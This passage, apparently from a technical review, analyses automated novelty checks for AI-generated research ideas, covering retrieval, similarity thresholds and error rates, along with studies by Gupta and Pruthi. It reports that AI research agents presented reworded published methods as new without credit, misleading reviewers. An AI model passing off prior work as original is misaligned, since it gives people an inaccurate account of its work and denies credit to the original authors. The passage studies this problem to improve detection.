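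The drop from 52 to eight is hard to explain. The two rankings shared about eight of their top ten papers on average, so for the drop to be this large, the paper that decided the verdict would almost always have to be one of the other two. An embedding search should also be good at finding the paper an idea came from. The experiment supports the general point that the choice of papers matters, but I expect a replication to find a smaller effect. Because the experiment contained no new ideas, a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the results can't show how many new ideas the complete system would wrongly reject.

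The wording of the prompt also had erratic effects. Shahid and colleagues used an optimization program to rewrite a simple prompt 12 times, and none of the new versions beat the original on the test ideas. Two versions with similar instructions scored 0% and 60% on a set of ten validation ideas. They consider the cause unclear, but the 0% may reflect answers in a format the software couldn't read, since getting all ten yes-or-no answers wrong is very unlikely.

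### Judging from memory and ranking candidates

According to Liu and colleagues, Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes and refines scientific hypotheses, reviews them in two steps. It first does a quick review based on the model's training knowledge and, if the user's research goal requires novelty, discards hypotheses it rates as not novel. It then reviews the rest more fully, searching the web or documents the user provides and summarizing known work for comparison.

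The quick review avoids searching for ideas that the model already recognises. However, its rejections are final, even though they rest on the weakest evidence, the model's memory. The fuller review can still reveal that a hypothesis is old when the model didn't recognise it, but it can't restore a new hypothesis that the model wrongly remembered as old.

Robin gathers its evidence before it judges. For each candidate hypothesis it prepares a literature report of 800 to 1,500 words, and then a model compares the candidates two at a time using these reports. The system converts the wins and losses into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used for ranking players in games. If two candidates have strengths *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the first should win a comparison with probability

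*s*<sub>1</sub> / (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)

A candidate with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.

There is some evidence that models are better at comparing than at scoring. Si and colleagues found that models predicted review scores poorly when asked directly, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 correctly identified which of two conference submissions had been accepted 71% of the time. Novelty seems harder to compare. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o and human researchers agreed on which of two ideas was more novel 66.5% of the time, the lowest agreement for any of the five criteria.

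A ranking also can't establish that any candidate is new, because one will come first even if all of them are old. And since novelty is only one of Robin's five criteria, an old candidate that is otherwise strong may rank near the top.

### When the search finds nothing

CoI-Agent passes an idea when its search returns no papers. Si and colleagues' rule does the same, since there is no paper for the idea to match. Separately, the AI Scientist rejects undecided ideas by default, although Shahid and colleagues describe it as passing them in one place and rejecting them in another.

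A search may find nothing only because the queries were poor or the database was unavailable. Liu, Qiu and colleagues list better handling of databases' rate limits among the remedies for papers that cite too few sources.

Take the earlier example of a check with a catch rate of 0.63 and a false-rejection rate of 0.10, and suppose 10% of searches fail, equally often for old and new ideas. If the check passes ideas by default after a failed search, its catch rate falls to 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.567 and its false-rejection rate to 0.09. If it rejects them by default, the rates rise to 0.667 and 0.19. Informedness is 0.477 either way, so the default only changes which kind of error the check makes.

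But passing an idea after an empty search gives the higher informedness if empty searches are more common for new ideas, which seems likely when the database is working properly. The best arrangement would pass an idea after a successful search with no close results and repeat the search after a technical failure.

### When one match is enough

Si and colleagues reject an idea if the judge matches it to even one paper. This makes sense because a single paper containing the whole idea proves that the idea is old, but each additional comparison adds another chance of a false match. If the judge wrongly matches 1% of papers, a new idea compared with ten papers has about a 10% chance of rejection, assuming the errors are independent. At 5%, the chance is about 40%. Requiring two matches would reduce these false rejections, but it would also let through most old ideas that appear in only one paper.

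The same rule can therefore be very lenient or very strict, depending on the judge and the papers. Si and colleagues' filter removed at most 1% of proposals in their own system. When Liu and colleagues ran a version of it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rejected 96% of 400 AI-generated ideas that it should have passed. None of these ideas was in the pool, and researchers later published at least part of each one. This version compared each idea with only the five most relevant papers, but a judge that answered yes for 48% of individual papers would still reject 96% of ideas if its answers were independent.

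One old part is poor evidence that a whole idea is old, because most research reuses something. Liu and colleagues also tested a check modelled on OpenNovelty, a system for assessing finished papers. The check splits a proposal into one to three contributions and compares each with ten papers. It wrongly rejected 11.5% of the 400 new ideas when every contribution had to be old for a rejection, and 55.8% when one old contribution was enough. The first rule already caught 379 of the 380 old ideas, which were disguised versions of 95 published papers, so the second could catch at most one more.

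### Whether the verdict is binding

The AI Scientist and the filter of Si and colleagues remove ideas without human review. This takes little effort, but false rejections tend to go unnoticed because people see only the ideas that passed. An advisory check keeps the idea and lets a person examine the supposed match.

How much this helps depends on which warnings the person follows. If people followed 90% of the same check's correct warnings but only 20% of its mistaken ones, the combined catch rate would be 0.57 instead of 0.63, and the false-rejection rate would be 0.02 instead of 0.10. Informedness would therefore rise slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55. The result would be the same as with a binding check if people followed every warning, and the check would have no effect if they ignored them all.

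AutoResearchClaw, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, has seven modes, and the user's choice of mode determines whether anyone sees the novelty check's advice before experiments begin. "CoPilot" mode pauses at the hypothesis stage, where the check runs. "Gate-Only" mode pauses one stage later, for a person to approve the experiment design. "Full-Auto" mode never pauses, so the system can run experiments and write a paper about an idea even if the check's advice was to abandon it.

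## How is similarity measured, and where should the threshold be set?

Novelty checks that use a threshold usually apply it to cosine similarity. This score is easy to calculate, but the threshold is hard to choose because a paper that only shares the idea's topic can score almost as high as one that contains the idea.

### Why papers on the same topic score high

If two texts have embeddings **a** and **b**, each a list of *n* numbers, their cosine similarity is

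cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*b*<sub>*n*</sub>) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

where ‖**a**‖ is the square root of *a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>².

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything clear on their own. For an invented example, suppose an embedding has only three, which measure how much a text concerns floods, cameras, and reading a depth off a fixed object. The river idea from the first section might be (4, 2, 1), and a paper on counting cars on flooded bridges with traffic cameras might be (4, 2, 0). Their similarity is

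(4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (√21 × √20) = 20 / 20.49 ≈ 0.98

The table adds two other papers from the earlier examples.

| Paper | Embedding | Similarity to the river idea |
|---|---|---|
| "Stage estimation from roadside video using piers" | (3, 2, 1) | 0.99 |
| Counting cars on flooded bridges | (4, 2, 0) | 0.98 |
| Measuring snow depth against fence posts | (0, 2, 1) | 0.49 |

Only the first paper contains the idea, but its score differs from the second paper's by just 0.01. The snow paper uses nearly the same method as the idea and scores lowest. Most of a typical abstract is about the topic, while the new idea may take up a sentence or two, so the topic has more influence on the embedding.

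How scientific embeddings are trained can make this worse. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) matched AI-generated ideas with papers published later, using SPECTER2, an embedding trained on which papers cite each other. A paper usually shares a topic with its references, but it would be hard to publish if it had the same idea as one of them. Jiang found that SPECTER2's similarity scores for AI research were bunched between 0.91 and 0.98, and warns that it compares topics and may miss differences in method.

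### Training a search to match ideas

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* gives an example in which a paraphrase of an idea was rated less similar to the original than several different ideas were. To correct this, the paper retrains the embedding on pairs of texts that share an idea.

The researchers started with 3,533 papers from language-processing conferences and 470 from two marketing journals. GPT-4o-mini summarized the main idea of each paper and then wrote up to ten variations on it. Rephrased variations express the same content in other words, partial ones keep only some of the content, and incremental ones add a small extension or merge the original with another idea. All three kinds count as not novel.

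Training then moves each variation closer to its original than to any other paper's idea. For a variation *g* of the original *s*, the training program reduces the quantity

−log [ exp(cos(*s*, *g*)/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(cos(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>, *g*)/*τ*) ]

where the sum runs over all the originals, including *s*, and *τ* is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction in brackets works like a probability of picking the right original. Suppose there are only three originals, *τ* is 0.05, and *g* has a similarity of 0.80 to its own original and 0.85 and 0.60 to the others. The fraction is then 27%. If training changes the similarities to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, it rises to 88%.

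The table shows how often an embedding called BGE placed the original among its top five results for the language-processing papers.

| Kind of variation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Partial | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| Incremental | 34.0% | 40.8% |

The untrained embedding already found nearly all the rephrased ideas, so the paraphrase in the opening example seems to be unusual. Training helped mostly with incremental ideas, but the trained search still missed the original for more than half of them. It's also debatable whether incremental ideas count as old. They would probably score a 2 or a 3 on Schopf and Färber's five-point scale, and many checks would accept a 3.

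A control experiment supports the suspicion about citations. Training BGE on pairs of papers and their references lowered the share of originals in the top five from 53% to 48% across all kinds of variation, while training it on shared ideas raised the share to 58%.

The full system also avoids a hand-set threshold. A language model compares the idea with each of the top five or ten results and scores each pair from 0 (identical or reworded) to 1 (a distinct direction). A decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules learned from labelled examples, turns these scores into a verdict. The researchers trained the tree on about 100 ideas and tested it on about 100 others, half of them old.

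The retrained search raised accuracy from 61% to 75% on language-processing ideas, but only from 73% to 75% on marketing ideas, a difference of about two ideas. A simple cosine threshold, modelled on the one that the idea generator SciMON uses to decide when to stop rewriting an idea, was 61% accurate in language processing and 49% accurate in marketing. With equal numbers of old and new ideas, *J* is twice the accuracy minus one. The full system therefore had a *J* of about 0.49 in both fields, while the cosine threshold had 0.22 in language processing and about zero in marketing.

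These results may overstate how well the embedding works, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the old ideas for both training and testing. The embedding may have partly learned how that model rewrites ideas, which wouldn't help it match two people's independent descriptions of the same idea.

### Relative neighbour density

Fields also differ in how tightly their papers cluster, so a similarity of 0.8 might be unusual in one field and ordinary in another. To correct for this, *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses relative neighbour density, which compares how densely papers cluster around an idea with how densely they cluster around nearby papers.

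The method first takes the *Q* papers closest to the idea and averages their cosine distances from it, where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. For an embedding **v** with nearest papers **v**<sub>1</sub>, …, **v**<sub>*Q*</sub>, this average is

ND(**v**) = (1/*Q*) · Σ<sub>*k*=1…*Q*</sub> [1 − cos(**v**, **v**<sub>*k*</sub>)]

"ND" stands for neighbour density, although a larger value means that the papers are further away. The method then takes the *P* papers closest to the idea and calculates the same average for each of them, using that paper's own *Q* nearest neighbours. The novelty score is the percentage of these *P* papers whose average is no larger than the idea's:

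score = 100 × (number of the *P* papers with ND ≤ ND of the idea) / *P*

Suppose the idea's average distance is 0.30, and 80 of the 100 papers around it have averages of 0.30 or less. The idea's score is 80, which means it is more isolated than most of its neighbours. In a field where every distance was half as large, the idea's average would be 0.15, but the same 80 papers would have averages of 0.15 or less, so the score would still be 80.

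Wang, Cui and colleagues use *P* = 100 and *Q* = 50. A small *P* makes the score noisy. If the neighbours were independent samples, the standard deviation of a score near 50 would be about 5 points with 100 neighbours and 16 points with 10.

The tests used a database of 25 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million from arXiv. The new ideas were abstracts of recent papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the journal *Nature Medicine*. The old ones were abstracts of highly cited earlier papers from the same two sources. A mixed test combined the old NeurIPS papers with the new medical ones. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new paper scores higher than a randomly chosen old one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

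| Method | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with ten retrieved papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

Plain distance did slightly better than the relative score within computer science, but it did worse than chance in the mixed test, which means that new medical papers usually had closer neighbours than old computer-science papers did. A single distance threshold for both fields would have rejected mostly the wrong papers. The relative score was nearly as accurate in the mixed test as within each field.

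However, the old papers in this test may have been too easy to tell apart from the new ones, as Wang, Cui and colleagues acknowledge. One was "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the design behind today's language models and has had many follow-ups. Papers like this sit in crowded regions because they were influential. An AI-generated idea that repeats an obscure paper without follow-ups could sit in a sparse region and get a high novelty score.

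Liu and Zhai found a related weakness when they tested the method against their own requirements for a novelty score. The score nearly always fell when they added a copy or paraphrase of the paper being scored to the pool, but it fell in only 53% of cases when they spread a quarter of the paper's claims across different papers in the pool.

They also compared spreading all the claims across many papers with putting them all into one. Putting them into one should lower the score more, because that earlier paper then contains nearly everything. Relative neighbour density behaved this way for only 7% of papers, compared with 69% for a metric that uses only the nearest paper. This is a serious problem because a novelty check's main task is to find the one paper that contains the idea. Even the good result on copies is weak evidence that the check would reject them, since any fall in the score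 counted as a success. With *Q* = 50, an exact copy changes one of the 50 distances to zero, which lowers the average by about 2%.

Another drawback of correcting for crowding is that it can hide differences in novelty between fields. Wang, Cui and colleagues show that if ideas are distributed like the papers around them, the ideas' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in every field. A threshold of 30 would then reject about 30% of ideas in each field, even if most ideas in one field were old and most in another were new.

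### LigBench's blended score

*LigBench*, a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), combines cosine similarity with a language model's opinion. The model first rates the idea's novelty from 0 to 5, with three already-scored papers as examples. The system then searches Semantic Scholar and calculates the idea's similarity to each result. It combines the highest similarity with the average:

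*m* = 0.6 × highest + 0.4 × average

The highest similarity has more weight because a single close paper can make an idea old. A curve then converts *m* to a novelty score between 0 and 5:

*s* = 5 / (1 + *e*<sup>12(*m* − 0.72)</sup>)

The score is 2.5 when *m* is 0.72, and it falls as *m* rises. Finally, with the model's rating written as *r*,

novelty = 0.7*s* + 0.3*r*

Suppose the closest paper to the river idea has a similarity of 0.85, the average is 0.70, and the model's rating is 3.5. Then *m* is 0.79, *s* is about 1.5, and the final novelty is 2.1.

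Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by comparing the results with human judgements of novelty. The blend had a correlation of 0.724 with these judgements, compared with 0.698 for the similarity score alone and 0.651 for the model's rating alone. This small gain is probably overstated, because they chose the weights using the same measure. Combining the highest and average similarity made a bigger difference. The correlation was 0.612 using only the average and 0.621 using only the highest.

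The blend can be lenient toward an idea that copies an existing paper. If the search returns an exact match, with a similarity of 1, and nine other papers that average 0.60, the overall average is 0.64, *m* is 0.856 and *s* is about 0.8. If the model rated the idea 4 before the search, its final novelty is about 1.8, only slightly below the average of 1.9 for GPT-4o's ideas in the benchmark's own results.

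LigBench doesn't set a threshold at which an idea stops counting as novel. The 0.72 in its curve comes from the range of similarities in its data, where the median was 0.71. It therefore marks a typical amount of overlap, not necessarily a lack of novelty.

### Thresholds in use

The table lists some thresholds that existing systems use. ScholarEval scores a research plan against retrieved papers. The details of ScholarEval and AutoResearchClaw come from the survey and tests by Liu and colleagues.

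| System | What it compares | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate filter of Si and colleagues | Two ideas from the same batch | Cosine similarity | 0.8 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Hypotheses and an earlier paper | Overlap in keywords and titles | 0.25 |
| *HindSight* | An AI-generated idea and a later paper | Cosine similarity with SPECTER2 | 0.96 |
| ScholarEval | A research plan and retrieved papers | Average of pairwise scores, from −10 to +10 | None |

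AutoResearchClaw has the lowest threshold of these, but it isn't necessarily the strictest, because keyword scores and cosine similarities aren't directly comparable. Two texts with ten keywords each must share four to reach 0.25 on its keyword score, but they can have a high cosine similarity without sharing any.

Cosine thresholds aren't comparable across embedding models either, because each model's similarities fall in a different range. A similarity of 0.90 would be well above average in LigBench's data, where the mean was 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.12. In Jiang's data, which used SPECTER2, a threshold of 0.90 would exclude almost no ideas, because nearly all of them matched some later paper even at 0.93. At 0.96, 81% of the ideas from a system that searched the literature still matched, compared with 42% from a model that didn't.

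The threshold also depends on the purpose of the comparison, even within one system. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies (2026)* describes a system that treats an idea as similar to an earlier paper if their cosine similarity is above 0.5, but treats two of its own ideas as duplicates only if theirs is above 0.8.

The risk of wrongly rejecting a new idea also depends on how many papers it is compared with, because each one adds another chance of a false match. If each paper has an independent 1% chance of falsely matching, a new idea has an 18% chance of being rejected with 20 papers and an 87% chance with 200. A threshold that works well in a small test may therefore reject almost everything when the system searches a large database.

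ScholarEval shows how much can depend on the threshold alone. It doesn't come with one, so Liu and colleagues first rejected ideas with an average score of zero or less, which caught none of their 380 old ideas. The best threshold they could find caught 359 of them but also rejected 29.5% of the new ideas, raising *J* from 0 to 0.65. They chose this threshold using the test data, so 0.65 is probably too optimistic, but the scores clearly contained information that the first threshold didn't use.

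### Deriving a threshold

Let *x* be the highest similarity between an idea and any paper. A sensible threshold for *x* depends on how common each score is among old and new ideas, *f*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>new</sub>(*x*); the share of ideas that are old, *π*; and the harm from passing an old idea, *C*<sub>pass</sub>, or rejecting a new one, *C*<sub>rej</sub>.

Accepting an idea only causes a loss if it is old, and rejecting it only causes a loss if it is new. The check should therefore reject the idea when

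*C*<sub>pass</sub> × P(old | *x*) > *C*<sub>rej</sub> × P(new | *x*)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an idea with score *x* is old are

P(old | *x*) / P(new | *x*) = [*f*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)] × [*π* / (1 − *π*)]

Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule:

*f*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) > (*C*<sub>rej</sub> / *C*<sub>pass</sub>) × ((1 − *π*) / *π*)

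The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among old ideas than among new ones. The check needs a higher ratio before it rejects an idea if false rejections are very harmful or old ideas are rare.

The following example is invented. Old ideas have an average score of 0.80 and new ones 0.70. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 30% of ideas are old. When two normal distributions have the same standard deviation *σ* and averages *μ*<sub>old</sub> and *μ*<sub>new</sub>, the rule gives a single threshold:

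*t* = (*μ*<sub>old</sub> + *μ*<sub>new</sub>)/2 + [*σ*² / (*μ*<sub>old</sub> − *μ*<sub>new</sub>)] × ln *R*

where *R* is the right side of the rule. If both errors cost the same, *R* is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, and the threshold is

*t* = 0.75 + (0.0036/0.10) × ln 2.33 ≈ 0.78

If a false pass is five times as bad as a false rejection, *R* falls to 0.47 and the threshold to about 0.72. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 ideas at these thresholds and at the midpoint of 0.75.

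| Threshold | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | *J* | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 91% | 37% | 0.54 | 27 | 259 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 61 | 142 |
| 0.78 | 63% | 9% | 0.54 | 111 | 64 |

If all errors count equally, 0.78 is the best of the three thresholds, with 175 errors compared with 203 at 0.75 and 286 at 0.72. If each false pass counts as five errors, 0.72 is best, with a total of 394 compared with 447 at 0.75 and 619 at 0.78.

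*J* is highest at a threshold of 0.75, which isn't the best choice in either case. *J* doesn't account for the share of old ideas or how harmful each type of error is, so maximizing it is the same as assuming that *R* is 1. In this example, that assumption would be right only if a false pass were 2.33 times as harmful as a false rejection.

The harm from each kind of error depends on how people use the system. If a model can write thousands more ideas for almost nothing, losing one new idea usually matters little, while an old idea that passes may waste an experiment. This favours a low threshold. A high threshold makes more sense if the check might discard a scientist's only promising idea, or if a person will review whatever passes.

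Now suppose that new ideas in a crowded field average 0.78 instead of 0.70. A threshold of 0.75 would reject about 69% of them, up from 20%. If both kinds of error were weighted equally, the rule would raise the threshold to about 0.94, which would flag fewer than 1% of old ideas. Old and new ideas would score so similarly that accepting nearly everything would be better than relying on the score. The highest *J* at any threshold would be only 0.13.

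The derivation is straightforward, but its inputs are hard to get. To estimate the two distributions, researchers need a set of ideas that are known to be old or new and that resemble the ones the system will produce. They also need a separate estimate of what share of the system's ideas are old, since a test set with equal numbers of old and new ideas doesn't provide one.

### How well single thresholds work

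Liu and colleagues tested single thresholds on their 380 disguised papers and 400 new ideas. For each idea, they used the highest score between it and any paper in its pool. They cross-validated the thresholds by choosing them on one part of the data and testing them on another.

The last column of the table roughly estimates how far apart the average scores of old and new ideas would have to be to produce each *J*. It assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, as in the invented example, where the averages were 1.7 standard deviations apart.

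| Score | *J* | Implied gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose embedding | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| SPECTER2 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| SciNCL, another embedding for scientific papers | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| BM25 | 0.57 | 1.6 |

The keyword score did best on disguised papers, probably in part because the prompts for the lighter rewrites allowed technical terms to remain. BM25 gives more weight to rare words like these.

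The searches usually found the right paper, even though the values of *J* were low. For a subset of 347 disguises, BM25 ranked the original paper first every time, and embedding search did so 87% of the time. The difficulty was interpreting the top paper's score, because the closest paper in the pool may still have a score that would be unremarkable for a new idea on another topic. When Liu and colleagues had a language model read only the nearest paper and decide whether it contained the idea, *J* rose to 0.88.

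The test may have been somewhat unfair to thresholds. The pools for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers each, while those for the new ideas held a median of 174. A larger pool gives a new idea more chances of a high similarity score, which makes it look less novel. A working system would face a similar problem, though, because some topics have far more papers than others.

### Attempts to calibrate a combined novelty score

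Liu and colleagues also tried to set a threshold on a more elaborate score while developing their own check, ClaimNov. The system uses a language model to divide an idea into one to four claims about what it contributes. It finds similar claims in earlier papers, and a model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). The system converts these ratings to values *e* from 0 to 1 and combines them in order, starting with the highest:

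coverage = (*e*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*e*<sub>2</sub> + 0.25*e*<sub>3</sub> + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

It then takes a weighted average of the coverage of all the claims. Claims about the research problem have the most weight (0.4), followed by results (0.3), methods (0.2) and resources such as datasets (0.1). The novelty score is 1 minus this average.

This formula lets unrelated claims dilute a decisive match. If one earlier claim covers the new claim completely and nine others are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a disguised paper scored 0.52 for novelty even though the original was in the pool and strongly covered three of the disguised paper's four claims. A threshold of 0.5 would have passed both this paper and a genuine ICLR spotlight paper, which scored 0.71.

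The first test was whether the scores of individual claims could separate 66 claims that reviewers had called novel from 159 that reviewers had called already established. Across six language models and three ways of choosing the earlier claims, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. Embedding similarity alone reached 0.61, so the ratings added essentially nothing. The individual ratings didn't seem to be the problem, since the models agreed with the majority of human annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. The scores were somewhat useful for ranking, placing a claim that a reviewer had praised as novel above another claim from the same paper 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

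The next trial used whole ideas, of which 106 had already been done and 32 were new. Rejecting ideas with a novelty score below 0.6 caught 46% of the done ideas and wrongly rejected 30% of the new ones (*J* = 0.16). Rejecting any idea with a claim rated 3 or higher caught 82% but wrongly rejected 78% (*J* = 0.04). A stricter rule, which rejected only ideas with a novelty score below 0.5 or a claim rated 4 or higher, rejected almost no new ideas but caught none of the done ones.

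Liu and colleagues concluded that the score could rank claims but that there was no good way to set a pass-or-fail threshold on it. In the final version of ClaimNov, a stronger language model reads the claims, the matching papers and the ratings, and gives the verdict.

The strict rule did much better in the main test, however, catching 349 of the 380 disguised papers (92%) and wrongly rejecting only 1.8% of the new ideas. One likely reason is that a disguised paper repeats all the main contributions of a single source, whereas other old ideas may match earlier work less completely. A developer who tuned a threshold only on disguised papers could therefore greatly overestimate how many old ideas it would catch in practice.

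## How does reworded prior work get past a check?

Reworded prior work gets past a novelty check mostly because the search doesn't return the paper that contains the idea. A model bases its queries on the idea's wording, so if the idea describes a known method in new terms, the queries use those terms too. The main evidence comes from two studies by Gupta and Pruthi, published together in July 2025 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference. In one, experts searched for copying in research documents written by AI systems. In the other, a model disguised 480 published papers, and the researchers measured how many of them automated detectors caught.

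### Experts told to look for copying

The expert study covered 50 AI-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the agent built by Si and colleagues. The other 14 were published examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from the AI Scientist's team. Twelve experts each assessed three of the 36 new documents, which they chose from five as the best matches for their expertise. They often spent more than an hour on one document. Gupta, the thirteenth expert, and one of the twelve assessed the 14 published examples.

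When Si and colleagues had asked researchers to rate the novelty of ideas from the same agent, the raters found them more novel than ideas written by human experts. Gupta and Pruthi changed the instructions. They told their experts to presume that a document was copied and to look for the source. The experts then scored each document on a five-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds one-to-one with the method in existing work |
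| 4 | A significant part of the method comes from a few earlier papers, without credit |
| 3 | The document is fairly similar to earlier papers, but the methods don't correspond exactly |
| 2 | The document slightly resembles earlier papers |
| 1 | The document is completely novel |

This scale runs in the opposite direction to Schopf and Färber's, on which 5 is the most novel.

Gupta and Pruthi checked the high scores with the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) still had a 4 or a 5 after this check. Another six lacked the source authors' confirmation, and including them raises the share to 36%. Only two documents scored 1. If the 50 documents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 24% would run from about 14% to 37%.

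### "Semantic resonance" and its source

One of the documents was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for estimating how far to trust a language model's answer. Si and colleagues had published it as an example of their agent's work. Gupta and Pruthi match it to *Generating with Confidence* by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), and point out that the proposal's "resonance graph" is what the earlier paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix. The other steps also match.

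| Step | Semantic Resonance | Lin, Trivedi and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Get several answers | Prompt the model in different ways to produce several solution attempts | Sample several answers to the same question |
| Compare them | "Cross-evaluate" each attempt against the others | Calculate the similarity of each pair of answers |
| Store the comparisons | "Resonance graph" | Weighted adjacency matrix |
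| Summarize them | "Resonance score" from the graph's connectivity and centrality | Uncertainty score from the graph's degrees or eigenvalues |
| Use the result | Convert the score to a calibrated uncertainty | Use the score to decide which answers to trust |

A weighted graph and a weighted adjacency matrix hold the same information. The graph has a point for each answer and a line between each pair, labelled with their similarity. The matrix lists the same similarities in rows and columns. If *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity of answers *i* and *j*, and there are *m* answers, one of the uncertainty scores in *Generating with Confidence* is

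*U* = 1 − (1/*m*²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>

For example, suppose a model gives three answers. Two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the entries add up to 3 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 5.2, and *U* is 1 − 5.2/9 ≈ 0.42. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.9, *U* would be about 0.07. A "resonance score" based on how strongly the answers connect to each other would measure the same thing.

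The proposal varies the prompts and has the language model compare its own answers, whereas Lin, Trivedi and Sun sample from one prompt and can use a separate, smaller model to compare the answers. Someone could argue that these differences amount to a new mechanism under Shahid and colleagues' definition. But the two methods share the same central idea of treating the answers as a weighted graph and estimating uncertainty from its structure.

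The new name also misled a human reviewer in Si and colleagues' study, who looked for earlier work and found none with exactly this idea because the earlier paper used another name. The reviewer knew of related methods that check whether several answers agree, but hadn't seen anyone build a resonance graph and use its properties to estimate uncertainty.

Nobody had asked the model to disguise anything, and Si and colleagues even instructed their agent not to copy the papers it retrieves. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that a model trained on published papers will reproduce their ideas, often rephrased and without attribution. Because the training data isn't public, a user can't reliably tell whether a passage is a synthesis, a paraphrase of one source or a mixture of several. The paper doesn't measure this, but its explanation fits the Semantic Resonance case.

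### Objections to the expert study

The conference's reviewers worried that telling experts to presume copying would make them see it where it didn't exist. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in software. People find more bugs when they assume there are some, and others can then confirm each bug objectively. The analogy is only partly right because, unlike whether a program crashes, the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4 is a matter of judgement.

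Scoring involved considerable judgement, as the source authors lowered the expert's score by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in 22%. One reviewer took this as a sign that a single expert's score was unreliable and asked for two or three independent assessments of each document. The lower scores also suggest that the source authors weren't simply claiming credit, which was another concern. The 24% already includes their corrections, but the 36% also counts six unconfirmed cases without such corrections, so it is much less secure.

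Gupta and Pruthi call 24% a lower bound, since more experts would probably have found more sources. That reasoning holds for copying the experts missed, but it doesn't account for the possibility that some confirmed cases were judged too harshly.

Gupta's double role as researcher and expert is another weakness. Before the main study, Gupta assessed ten of the published examples and gave six of them a 4 or a 5. The source authors also checked these scores, and some may have come down. The remaining 40 documents contained six confirmed cases (15%) if all six scores stayed at 4 or above, and 12 (30%) if none did. The problem therefore doesn't depend on Gupta's own assessments, although its size might.

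The study also had no human-written documents for comparison. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find complaints about copying in the peer reviews of 990 papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers had made complaints equivalent to a score of 4 or 5 for 0.8% of the papers at one conference, 6.3% at another, and about 3% overall.

This comparison is weak because those reviewers hadn't been told to look for copying. Gupta and Pruthi argue that experts miss it without such an instruction, so the true rate among human papers could be well above 3%. A better test would give experts a mix of human and AI-written proposals without telling them which is which. The lack of such a test matters more for the claim that AI systems copy more than people do than for novelty checks, which have to catch old ideas regardless of how often people reuse them.

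In an August 2025 *Nature* feature on AI and plagiarism by the journalist Ananya, the AI Scientist's developers also disputed the findings. They argued that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common among human authors. This is a reasonable objection to the word "plagiarism", which suggests misconduct. But if an earlier paper contains the whole idea, the idea isn't new and the novelty check failed, even if the missing citation was an innocent mistake.

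### 480 deliberate disguises

The expert study shows that old ideas get through, but not where the checks fail. To find out where, Gupta and Pruthi needed proposals whose sources they knew, so they had an agent based on GPT-4o write 480 of them, each restating one published paper's idea in different words. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to detect the copying under different conditions.

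| Detector | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Language model given the source paper | About 89% |
| GPT-4o with Semantic Scholar search | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin | 0 of 36 |

OpenScholar is a research system that answers scientific questions by searching open-access papers, and Turnitin is a commercial plagiarism detector used by universities. Their failure to catch any of the 36 cases doesn't prove that they would never catch one, because a detector with a true catch rate of 8% would still miss all 36 about one time in 20.

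The difference between the first row and the next two shows how much the search matters. As in the first section, the catch rate is the share of sources found multiplied by the share of found sources that the judge recognises. Call the share found *r*. For Claude,

0.513 = *r* × 0.89, so *r* ≈ 0.58

and for GPT-4o,

0.685 = *r* × 0.89, so *r* ≈ 0.77

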